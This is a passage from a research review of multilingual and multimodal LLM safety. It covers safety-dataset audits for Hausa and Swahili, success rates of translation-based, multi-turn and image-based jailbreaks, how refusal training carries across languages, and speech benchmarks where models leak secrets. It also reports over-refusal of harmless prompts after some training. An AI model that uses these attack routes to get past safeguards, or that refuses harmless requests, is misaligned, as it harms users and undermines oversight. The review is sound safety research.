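Even the native Hausa data is less useful for training refusals than it looks in the table. Four of the five native sets are collections of social-media posts. Three of these are labelled for abuse, and one is labelled only for positive or negative sentiment. Posts labelled for abuse can be used to train a filter to recognize insults, but they contain no examples of how a chatbot should answer someone who asks for help with a crime. The fifth set has just 14 test prompts per language.

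Some of the data is also hard or impossible to get. The repository for NaijaOffens, a set of offensive tweets in Nigerian languages, contains none of the 17,150 tweets it advertises. The public release of TukaBench had 300 Hausa prompts at the time of the audit, compared with 986 in the paper. In Swahili, the larger problem is double counting. One resource has 101,014 labelled items, but it combines three existing collections, two of which the audit also lists separately.

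A language's resource level partly predicts the gaps in its safety data. Origin and access both get steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa. Harm coverage does not decline steadily, since French and Swahili each have native data for four of the six categories and Hausa has it for two. Swahili has native data on misinformation, which French lacks, because researchers in Kenya studied an election. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that the data reflects what each research community has had the means and reasons to build.

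The audit found no native French data on extremism or misinformation, and cost doesn't easily explain the gap. French speakers are easy to hire, and many work for companies and universities that could pay for a few hundred prompts. Researchers apparently didn't make collecting this data a priority, perhaps because they thought translated data was good enough.

Agreement between annotators is worst in Swahili. In one set of Kenyan posts, it was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best figure for Hausa was 0.75. The Kenyan annotators were local fact-checkers, so Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories that people in several countries used to grade speech: derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Most portions of the data have no reported agreement figure. For one Hausa dataset, the researchers limited repeated labelling to protect annotators from abusive text.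 This was reasonable, but it means users of the data have less evidence that the labels are right.

One project put Hausa and Swahili through the same process of machine translation and checking, so the quality of the results can be compared directly. The project set 70 as the lowest acceptable translation score. Swahili policy documents scored 93.3, but the Hausa ones scored 66.4, and the project released them anyway. Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the translation system could handle the language in ordinary dialogue. The same effort can evidently produce worse data in one language than in another. The illustrative sum leaves out this difference because it uses a single price for all 100 languages.

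Onuoha and colleagues also suggest that missing data helps explain why current models are still vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns in low-resource African languages. They cite 2026 tests by Marx and Dunaiski, in which models mostly resisted single harmful prompts translated into such languages but gave harmful answers to roughly 42–71% of multi-turn attacks. The only multi-turn safety data the audit found for content harms in Hausa and Swahili was synthetic and machine-translated. But Onuoha and colleagues describe the multi-turn rates as comparable to those in English. If so, there is little safety gap between languages to explain, and the weakness more likely lies in how models handle long conversations in any language.

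The audit is limited because only one person rated each portion and the search was not exhaustive. The team thinks it probably missed some Hausa and Swahili resources. The audit also covers only what researchers have published or described, so it would not include, for example, Hausa data on self-harm that a large developer may have bought and kept private.

### The imbalance across safety research

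Wider surveys show that much of the field works only in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". All came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main organization for research on language technology. The team discarded 28% as unrelated and recorded the languages studied in the rest. In 2024, 118 papers dealt only with English and 35 included another language. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

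Yong and colleagues describe the imbalance as growing, which is true of the number of papers. English-only papers outnumbered those covering other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the share of safety papers covering other languages was nearly the same in 2023 (about 24%) and 2024 (23%), so work in other languages has recently had about the same growth rate as work in English, from a much smaller base.

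Datasets show nearly the same imbalance as papers. The survey by Röttger and co-authors, which Krasnodębska and colleagues cited, found that 78% of datasets were English-only. These surveys measure what researchers publish, which is only indirect evidence of what companies use for training. Yong and colleagues looked at reports on 24 top-ranked models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it.

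None of this measures how much safety data exists for speech or video, because Yong and colleagues sorted papers by language and topic, and Onuoha and colleagues sorted datasets by language and type of harm. For agents, the audit describes one relevant Swahili dataset but leaves it out of the main comparison because its tasks concern fraud and leaks of private information. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed the dataset to a joint test by several governments. It has 156 tasks per language, a minority written in Kenya and the rest machine-translated. A model graded the agents' behaviour, and its grades differed most from human grades in Swahili, Telugu and Hindi, so even if models wrote all the tasks, a developer would have to pay Swahili speakers to find out whether its agents were safe.

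## Safety training across languages, and translation as a remedy

In 2023 and 2024, translating a harmful request into a low-resource language was often enough to get an answer from the best models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes two of the early results. In one, translated prompts succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. In the other, harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues found an even wider difference. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to between 25% and 38% of the prompts it understood in each of nine low-resource languages, and to at most 2% in each of nine high-resource ones.

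### What has changed since

Translating a harmful prompt is now rarely enough to get a harmful answer from the large commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, put 47 harmful prompts to seven models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, so a small gap probably remains, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

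Long conversations were far more dangerous. The table gives the average share that ended in a harmful answer.

| Language | Automated tests, seven models | Human testers, three models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The rates in English were about as high as in Afrikaans and higher than in the other languages, so this weakness is not mainly a language gap. The low rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the models often gave irrelevant replies in those languages, which Marx and Dunaiski counted as not harmful.

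They concluded that translation quality determines whether such attempts succeed, partly because native speakers who corrected the translations got more harmful answers than the automated tests did. But the English rate also rose by 15 points, even though the English prompts needed no translation. The human testers could also respond to what a model wrote, and they tested only three of the seven models.

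The samples were small, with 47 single prompts and 55 conversations. They were also unusual, because the study kept only prompts that machine translation handled especially well. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were already old when the study appeared.

*LSR* seems to contradict these results. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35–55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. However, this is weak evidence of a safety gap between languages. *LSR* used only 14 prompts per language and recognized most refusals by looking for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as a harmful answer. The English prompts were also blunt, while the others had a cultural or historical setting, which could itself have made refusals less likely.

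Small open models are still much less safe in some languages than in English. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of prompts in English, 40.1% in Bengali and 48.6% in Swahili. The problem extends beyond languages that the technology industry overlooks to official languages of the European Union. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that the same model had an unsafe rate of 0.6% in English, 34% in Slovenian and 35% in Latvian. The 70B version's rates were only 7% in Slovenian and 6% in Latvian. The two versions presumably had similar safety data, so the larger one's better grasp of these languages probably explains much of the difference.

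### Translated safety data in Llama 2

Shen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether translated safety data can close the safety gap between languages. They started with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. They took Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers and used the translation model NLLB-1.3B to translate it from English into nine other languages. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

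They first fine-tuned the model on good answers in all ten languages together. Then they trained a reward model on translated preference data and used it for reinforcement learning. To test the results, they translated harmful prompts into each language, translated the replies back into English and had GPT-4 classify them. The table shows the share of relevant replies that were harmful, with Meta's chat version of the model for comparison.

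| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. For the model that also had reinforcement learning, the total reductions were 11.4 and 2.4 points. The paper reports larger reductions for the high-resource languages (23.0 points with fine-tuning alone and 14.4 with both), apparently because it calculates them from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%. The corrected figures still show larger reductions in the high-resource languages, but the difference is smaller.

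Most of the difference appeared during safety training, so a large gap can reflect successful safety training in English as well as failure in other languages.

Reinforcement learning undid some of the progress from fine-tuning in both high-resource and low-resource languages. The reward model was right only 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and was no better than guessing in low-resource ones. A method designed to make it more consistent still left it at chance in low-resource languages.

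Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on one language at a time. Training on a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and training on a low-resource language helped in neither group. Even training on refusals in Hausa, for example, did not teach the model to refuse in Hausa. They used this result as part of their evidence that pretraining is the bottleneck.

### Is pretraining the bottleneck?

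Poor translation could have produced the same results. If NLLB garbled the Kamba examples, the model was trained on garbled refusals, and the reward model was comparing two garbled answers. Its accuracy would then be close to chance however well the underlying model handled Kamba. The same translator produced the test prompts and translated the replies. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that this adds noise to the measurements, but poor translation may also have weakened the training. They could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

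The low-resource rates are also based on few replies, because irrelevant replies were excluded from the calculation. Even after fine-tuning, only 28.2% of the model's replies in these languages were relevant, compared with 37.8% in the high-resource group. The remaining replies were to prompts the model could follow, which may not have been the same prompts before and after training.

Extra pretraining lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both groups, but this result does not test the pretraining explanation, because the added text included none of the five low-resource languages. For this comparison, Shen and colleagues used ALMA, an existing model based on Llama 2. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023), who built ALMA in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, gave it extra text in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. The small improvement in Hausa and Kamba must therefore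 have come from something other than additional text in those languages.

The pretraining explanation may still be right. The larger Llama 3.1 model's better results in Latvian and Slovenian fit this explanation fairly well, and a model can't refuse a request it can't read. But the Llama 2 experiment doesn't show that good safety data would have failed, because the training probably never included good safety data in the languages that mattered most.

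### How far English training carries over

English-only training has succeeded most clearly in reducing toxic language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They gave the models the beginnings of toxic passages in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 2 7B, the same base model that Shen and colleagues used, it fell from 55.5% to 21.4%.

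Li and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism. The same units inside the model became active before toxic text in many languages, and English training made them less active in all of those languages. The training worked less well in languages that the model had not linked closely to English. They measured this link by testing whether the model's internal representation of a sentence could be used to find its translation. In mGPT, Hindi, Korean and Czech improved least.

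Training a model to avoid toxic words probably carries over to other languages more easily than training it to refuse. A model can become less toxic by making certain words less likely, but to refuse a polite request for help with fraud, it has to recognize the purpose. Li and colleagues contrast their result with the weaker evidence that refusals carry over. Their 17 languages were limited to those a commercial toxicity classifier supported, which excluded most low-resource languages. The training also made the continuations somewhat less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied.

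The RefusEU experiments show that refusals carry over between languages more than their main conclusion suggests. Krasnodębska and colleagues took two Llama models whose refusal mechanism other developers had disabled, and trained them with DPO to refuse again. The table shows average unsafe rates on 1,400 test prompts per language. The lower-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

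| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all languages | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all languages | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Training on English data alone removed most of the unsafe answers in both models. It worked better than the multilingual data for the small model but clearly worse for the large one. After English-only training, the large model still gave unsafe answers to 13.5% of the Slovak prompts and 19.8% of the Slovenian ones. The large model's results support the paper's conclusion that English data is not enough. But the multilingual set was 12 times as big, so its advantage could have come partly from the number of examples.

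Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the small model on each language separately with the same number of pairs, which allows a fairer comparison. In seven of the 11 other languages, including Lithuanian and Latvian, training on English data produced a lower unsafe rate than training on data in the language itself. On average, the unsafe rate was 2.7% after training in English and 3.4% after training in the language of the test. Safety training carried over much less from other languages to English. Training on Latvian left an unsafe rate of 35% in English.

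A lack of refusals in Latvian therefore seems a poor explanation for the small model's unsafe answers in Latvian. However, English-only training had the side effect that the small model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe, but it's a poor answer to someone who asked about suicide in Slovak and can't read English.

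Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added translated data to English data. They updated less than 1% of the parameters of Google's Gemma 2 9B, choosing those that seemed most involved in refusing. The average rate of harmful responses on two sets of multilingual prompts changed as follows.

| Safety data | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.80% | 12.32% |
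| English only | 1.16% | 3.87% |
| English and translations | 0.19% | 2.29% |

Training on English alone produced 73% of the full improvement on the first set and 84% on the second, and adding the translations produced the rest. When Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of the training data, the average harmful rate in the missing languages still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on the second set, though Bengali improved less than Nepali. The starting rates differ between the paper's tables, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their exact size.

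Both projects had an advantage over Shen and colleagues because they started with models, Gemma 2 and Llama, that had already received safety training from their developers, possibly in several languages. Disabling a model's refusals doesn't necessarily erase everything that supported them, so English examples may have strengthened or restored an existing ability to refuse in Korean or Czech, which is easier than creating one. Most of the projects' languages also have far more text online than Kamba.

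Safety training seems to carry over much less well to African languages. Oppong and colleagues looked for the English refusal signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili prompts and nearly always found less than 10% of it. Sometimes the activity shifted slightly in the opposite direction. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Native speakers who read the replies also rated Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili, so the measurement seems somewhat related to behaviour.

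However, it doesn't show how often the models would refuse. Oppong and colleagues estimated that the chance of a standard refusal was only about 1% across the African languages, but they published no matching estimate for English. Models can also refuse in unexpected words, and Amharic text often came out corrupted. A more informative result is one reply from Mistral, which complied with the harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili. The model had understood the request well enough to answer it, so at least in that case, the problem was not a failure to read Swahili.

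Sparse Weight Editing provides further evidence of this kind. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the method changes a small part of a model so that harmful requests in low-resource languages produce internal activity more like that produced by harmful requests in a high-resource language. In tests in eight languages, it made attacks succeed less often, with little effect on general reasoning and without the usual training on examples. This would hardly be possible unless the model already represented some of the harm in a usable form.

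Pretraining may therefore matter in two ways. A model needs enough text in a language to understand a request, and it also needs to link the language to English closely enough for refusals learned in English to apply. This link seems to be good enough for most European languages but often poor for Twi or Hausa. Safety data in Hausa might create the link directly, but none of these experiments tested this with good Hausa data.

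### How translation works, and what it loses

Translation is the obvious way to get safety data in a new language because English refusals already exist. A careful project has five steps:

1. Collect harmful English requests with suitable refusals, along with harmless requests and helpful answers.
2. Translate both the requests and the answers, often with a dedicated translation system.
3. Translate the results back into English, compare them with the originals and discard those that differ too much.
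4. Have native speakers correct the remaining errors.
5. Adapt the examples to local life by changing names, places, institutions and turns of phrase.

Oppong and colleagues translated prompts with Google Translate, then had native speakers correct them and write localized versions, which other speakers checked. They made this data for testing, but a developer could produce training data the same way. A project with a small budget stops after the second or third of these steps.

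Standard translation systems can corrupt code, formulas and web addresses. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project that avoided this by translating preference data with a large language model and filtering out poor results. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. A developer with a fixed budget should probably translate fewer examples and spend more on checking them.

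Back-translation catches many errors and shows how much translation quality varies. In tests by Marx and Dunaiski, the wording of the back-translated prompts overlapped with the originals by 0.67 for Afrikaans and 0.48 for isiXhosa, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a translation can closely match the original after back-translation and still be wrong for safety training. If a translator replaces an ethnic slur with the group's ordinary name, the back-translated English may look almost the same as the original, but the training example now pairs a refusal with an inoffensive word. A model trained on many such examples could start refusing harmless questions about the group.

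Translation can also distort slang and tone. A threat can sound like a joke, and a casual question can become stiffly formal. Real users don't write like that, so a model trained on translated data may learn to refuse a formal request for drugs but miss the same request in slang. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite work showing that harms that depend on a combination of meanings often change in translation, so safety systems miss them. Nor can translation add local harms that are missing from the English data, such as the one in the Filipino question about the Badjao.

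A developer can also translate while the model is in use, turning the user's request into English and the reply back into the user's language, so that English safety training applies directly. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this on harmless writing tasks and found that it made the small Llama models' answers more fluent and correct in lower-resource languages, but helped the large model little. Lemofouet and colleagues report that translating text into English before checking it for toxicity works better than using multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. This approach needs no new safety data, but every request has to pass through a translator, which can lose slang or a threat.

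### What native and adapted data add

Most direct evidence in favour of local data comes from filters, which are separate models that check requests or answers. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the developers of SEALGuard, a filter for Southeast Asian languages, used 266,000 prompts in nine languages, some collected locally and others translated. Its success rate at blocking harmful prompts was 48% better than that of LlamaGuard, Meta's filter. This shows that data from the region helps, but not whether the locally collected prompts helped more than the translated ones, because SEALGuard used both.

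Two other filters come closer to the right comparison. CultureGuard, trained on data that models had adapted to each culture and native speakers had checked, beat filters trained on translated English data in non-English tests. LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added simple translations to its training data. Lemofouet and colleagues report both results. Because a filter only has to recognize harm, neither result shows how much better a chatbot would refuse after training on native data.

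*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to refuse harmful prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The prompts were conversational and contained native text from a popular local forum and Singapore communities on Reddit. GPT-4o wrote the refusals with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms. The model was SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, and it was trained on 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

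After this training, the model refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts, up from 9.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.2% to 1.0%. The rate of toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, although the abstract gives 99%. The final rates of refusals and toxic answers add up to more than 100%, so most of the answers that counted as toxic must also have been refusals. Some probably repeated an offensive word while declining to help, so the rate of harmful answers may have been well below 8.7%.

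Safety training needed harmless examples as well as harmful ones. The best model used supervised fine-tuning followed by Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only one answer per request, labelled good or bad. DPO needs two answers to compare, and the harmless prompts had only one each, so the DPO stage used only harmful prompts. The resulting model refused 24.0% of harmless prompts. When Lim and colleagues restricted KTO to harmful prompts as well, the model refused 30.6%. The missing harmless examples, rather than the choice of DPO, seem to have caused the over-refusal. A project that translates only harmful requests would risk the same problem.

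Singlish is an easy case in some respects, because it shares much of its vocabulary with English and there was plenty of local text to collect. Lim and colleagues also had no version of the model trained on translated data for comparison, so the results show that native prompts can work very well, but not that they were necessary.

The tests in African languages suggest that localizing prompts won't solve the problem on its own. Oppong and colleagues estimated the chance of a refusal at 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for localized versions. If a model doesn't refuse the plain Hausa translation of a harmful request, it probably won't refuse a more idiomatic version either.

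For harms that people recognize everywhere, carefully checked translations may be good enough, though no experiment has compared them on equal terms with data written by native speakers. The case for paying native speakers to write data is stronger for local harms, slang and euphemisms. The dataset audit found no Hausa data on self-harm, and a few hundred prompts written by people who know how Hausa speakers talk about suicide could be more useful than thousands of translated questions about hacking.

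### An experiment to separate the causes

In Hausa, the effects of missing safety data are hard to separate from those of thin pretraining, because both kinds of data are scarce and translation is unreliable. Oppong and colleagues wanted a control language in which a model was moderately capable and had received safety training, but they found none suitable for open models of the size they studied. Researchers could create this contrast by artificially restricting a model's training data in a well-resourced language.

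Korean would be a good choice because it has plenty of text and many speakers who can write and check examples, and it shares less with English than French does. The researcher would pretrain two small models from scratch on the same amount of text. One model's text would include a normal amount of Korean. The other's would include only about as much Korean as there is Hausa in a typical model's training text, with English making up the difference. The researcher would then make two copies of each model and give them different safety training. One copy would be trained only on English examples, and the other on the same total number, half in English and half written in Korean by Korean speakers. Both sets would include harmless requests.

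The four resulting models should have different safety gaps depending on the cause.

| Korean text in pretraining | Safety data | If safety data is the cause | If pretraining is the cause | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | English | Large gap | Large gap | Large gap |
| Little | English and Korean | Small gap | Large gap | Large gap |
| Plenty | English | Large gap | Small gap | Large gap |
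| Plenty | English and Korean | Small gap | Small gap | Small gap |

In a fourth possible outcome, either remedy is enough on its own, and only the first model has a large gap. Korean speakers should write the test prompts and judge the replies, and the score should leave out prompts that a model didn't understand. The models would also have to be large enough to learn to refuse reliably in English, or they would have no reliable refusals to carry over to Korean.

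Shen and colleagues tried to test the second row, but with machine translations of doubtful quality. The researcher could measure the damage from translation by training another copy of the model pretrained on little Korean, using deliberately poor translations instead of the Korean writers' examples. If native examples closed the gap and poor translations didn't, the failure in Llama 2 would look much more like a translation problem than a limit set by pretraining.

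A follow-up in Hausa could then use copies of an existing base model. Some copies would train on more ordinary Hausa text and others on the same amount of extra English, and then all of them would receive safety training. Safety training would come last because Lemofouet and colleagues report that teaching a new language to a model that already refuses harmful requests can weaken its refusals, even when the new text is harmless.

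## Safety training across images and speech, and text as a substitute

When a developer connects a camera or microphone to a language model, the model keeps the refusals it learned from text. Whether those refusals work on images and sounds depends on how these inputs reach the model and whether the words of the request already reveal the harm.

### How pictures and sounds reach a language model

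In most models that accept images, an encoder and a projection layer, or projector, turn the picture into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model can process alongside the user's words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in many safety experiments, represents each picture with 576 vectors. Audio models have a similar design, with an encoder for sound.

The developer usually starts with a language model that already refuses harmful requests. Yang and colleagues explain that the first stage of joining the parts trains only the projector, using captioned pictures, so that the language model can predict each caption. The language model can do this even if the projector places the vectors for a picture of a gun far from the vector for the word "gun". In LLaVA, the image vectors were more than 30 times as far from the text vectors as the text vectors were from each other.

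A model may describe a picture of a gun correctly and still fail to refuse a harmful request about it. If the picture produces internal activity much like that of a harmful sentence, the refusal learned from text should work. If it doesn't, this is mismatched generalization, because the model understands an input that its safety training never covered. A picture and a question can also be harmless separately but dangerous together, in which case the model has to work out their combined meaning before it has any reason to refuse.

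### Unlearning harmful answers with text alone

The best-known argument for text-only safety training is the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues with two LLaVA models. They froze the encoder and the projector and changed only the language model, using harmful and harmless questions without any pictures. Training lowered this sum:

$$\text{loss} = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refusal}} + L_{\text{drift}}$$

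L_harm is the ordinary loss on a harmful answer, and its minus sign means training makes that answer less likely. L_refusal is the loss on a refusal such as "I cannot assist with this". L_drift measures how far the model's predictions on harmless questions have moved from those of the original model, and including it keeps the model useful.

They compared this with training on pictures paired with text. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to two sets of attacks that use pictures, as judged by a safety classifier.

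| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, FigStep pictures | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Refusal training, FigStep pictures | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Refusal training, JailBreakV pictures | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Text-only unlearning gave the lowest rates in about a sixth of the time. However, the comparison puts training with pictures at a disadvantage. FigStep is small and contains only pictures of written instructions, while JailBreakV draws on eight sources. Switching from FigStep to JailBreakV made ordinary refusal training almost as good as text-only unlearning on one of the tests. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes pictures. But they didn't try unlearning with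 JailBreakV, so the experiment can't show how much a broad set of pictures would add.

Computing time is also a fairly small concern, because even the slow runs took less than 15 hours on a single graphics processor. Collecting the pictures is more expensive, and the training times don't include it.

### When the question gives the harm away

*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that text-only safety training did not require unlearning. Ordinary fine-tuning on text made LLaVA-1.5-7B respond safely to 96.4% of the prompts in one older image benchmark and 99.6% in another. The best method using image-text pairs reached 96.6% and 99.9%. Across the paper's comparisons, text-only training came within about one percentage point of training with images.

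In their tests, textual unlearning made the model respond safely, but the model also began to repeat itself, and its scores on two tests of general ability fell to zero. In Chakraborty and colleagues' version, accuracy on questions about pictures had stayed at about 68% and the answers had become less repetitive. The results may depend on how researchers set up the method. A gentler form of unlearning kept most of the model's abilities in Hu and colleagues' tests.

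Hu and colleagues doubted that the good results showed any understanding of pictures. In the older benchmarks, the written question usually described the harmful thing in the picture. A picture of gambling, for example, came with a question about an online gambling site. A model could therefore refuse based on the question alone.

To measure this, they gave a safety classifier each picture with its question, then the question alone. In one benchmark, the classifier flagged 54.8% of the pairs, and nearly all of those (54.4% of the total) were also flagged without the picture. The difference was less than one percentage point in all four benchmarks they checked.

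This measurement is weaker than it looks, because the classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, may have made little use of the pictures. It is designed to check conversations, and when Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, gave it three sets of pictures without a conversation, it labelled every picture safe. A classifier that makes little use of pictures would give nearly the same label with or without them, even if they mattered. The examples Hu and colleagues print do show the problem clearly, though.

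The objection may not account for all of Chakraborty and colleagues' results. In one example, the user shows the model a picture of drug equipment and asks how to plant the objects on a plane and escape undetected. The question never mentions drugs, but after text-only unlearning the model identified the objects as crack pipes and declined because of their link to drug use, so it had evidently used the picture. The question sounds suspicious even without the picture, though, so the example is only weak evidence that text-only training works when the picture is the only sign of harm.

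### Harmless parts, harmful whole

*VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), includes the example of a rooftop photograph sent with the message "I've always wondered what falling feels like". The message alone could be about skydiving, and the photograph alone just shows a building, but together they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide. A good reply would ask whether the user is safe and offer help.

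A text dataset could include hundreds of requests about suicide without preparing the model for this one. If the model were taught to refuse the sentence itself, it would also refuse to talk about skydiving. The training data has to show that the right answer depends on the picture.

Hu and colleagues built their own benchmark, VLSBench, out of 2,241 question-image pairs. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions to sound harmless, then paired them with pictures that supplied the missing context. The table shows how often models still gave unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

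| Model | No added training | Text only | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.4% | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 91.4% | 85.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.2% | 32.6% | 21.6% |

Image-text pairs worked better than text in all three models, as Hu and colleagues emphasize. But in Qwen2-VL, the most capable of the three, text produced 83% of the improvement that image-text pairs did, compared with 50% and 31% in the two LLaVA models. A model that understands pictures better may also make better use of safety training in text, although three models are too few to establish this. The text and image-text datasets also differed in content, so the pictures may not account for all of the image-text pairs' advantage.

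Fine-tuning on image-text pairs also lowered Qwen2-VL's score on a test of general ability with pictures from 53.8 to 30.3, while fine-tuning on text lowered it only to 46.5.

Every pair in VLSBench is harmful, so a model can do well by treating everything as dangerous. Palaskar and colleagues asked several models to classify the pairs. The small model Phi-3.5V labelled 91% of them unsafe, but it was right only 56% of the time on their own test, which includes many harmless pairs. GPT-5 labelled only 42% of the VLSBench pairs unsafe but was right 82% of the time on their test. GPT-5 may have missed many real dangers in VLSBench or disagreed with some of the labels.

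Palaskar and colleagues' test is better suited to separating these problems. People rated the picture, the text and the combination in each of its 8,187 pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe. When all three were unsafe, models classified about 90% of the combinations correctly. When the picture and text were safe but the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%.

In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had rated both the picture and the text correctly, so a better image encoder would probably not have prevented them. In the other 66%, it had misjudged at least one part, so better perception or more safety data about single pictures could still help. These figures measure classification, and a model that classifies a pair wrongly might still respond sensibly to the user. Some of the errors also only confused borderline with unsafe.

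Hu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 200 pairs with a written description, which should make models much safer if their main difficulty is converting pictures into vectors. Qwen2-VL's safe responses rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, but InternVL2.5's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. Two text-only language models also gave unsafe answers to most of the described scenes. These small models apparently lacked practice at combining harmless-looking facts, whether or not one of the facts was a picture.

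### Speech: the words and the voice

Text-only safety training works best for speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same harmful requests in writing and in speech, in English and Chinese. Without special attacks, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of the explicitly harmful requests, and speech made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro refused more of the English requests in clean speech (92.1%) than in writing (82.5%).

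Private information was less safe in speech than in text, at least with Google's models. The test gave each model a secret, such as an account number or a password-like key, and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if it restated the secret. Gemini 3 Pro leaked 23.9% of the secrets in text, 77.7% in clean speech and 81.2% in speech with varied voices and background noise. Gemini 3 Flash leaked 68.5% in text and about 90% in speech.

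The open models leaked most of the secrets in both text and speech, though slightly fewer in speech. Qwen3-Omni, for example, leaked 72.6% in text and 69.5% in clean speech. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model with good safeguards in text, so it was the only one where they could fail to carry over to speech. Some of these "leaks" may not be very dangerous, since a user who reads out an account number may well want to hear it back. That doesn't explain the difference between text and speech, because the requests were the same in both.

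Language can widen the gap further. Gemini 3 Pro leaked 22.3% of more personal secrets, such as a health problem, in varied English speech and 68.0% in Chinese. When asked, it recognized most of the Chinese material as private, so it had understood the words.

The hardest tests used requests that seem harmless when transcribed. In one, a child asks how to use a power drill. A good answer would take the child's voice into account and suggest asking an adult for help. GPT-4o-Audio gave the child direct instructions every time. Wang and colleagues then asked each model to identify the voice or background sound. In a separate test, they added the fact missing from the transcript to the prompt. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

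| What the audio reveals | Identified it when asked | Responded to it in audio | Responded to it in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| A child is listening | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| The speaker's speech is slurred | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| The speaker is angry | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

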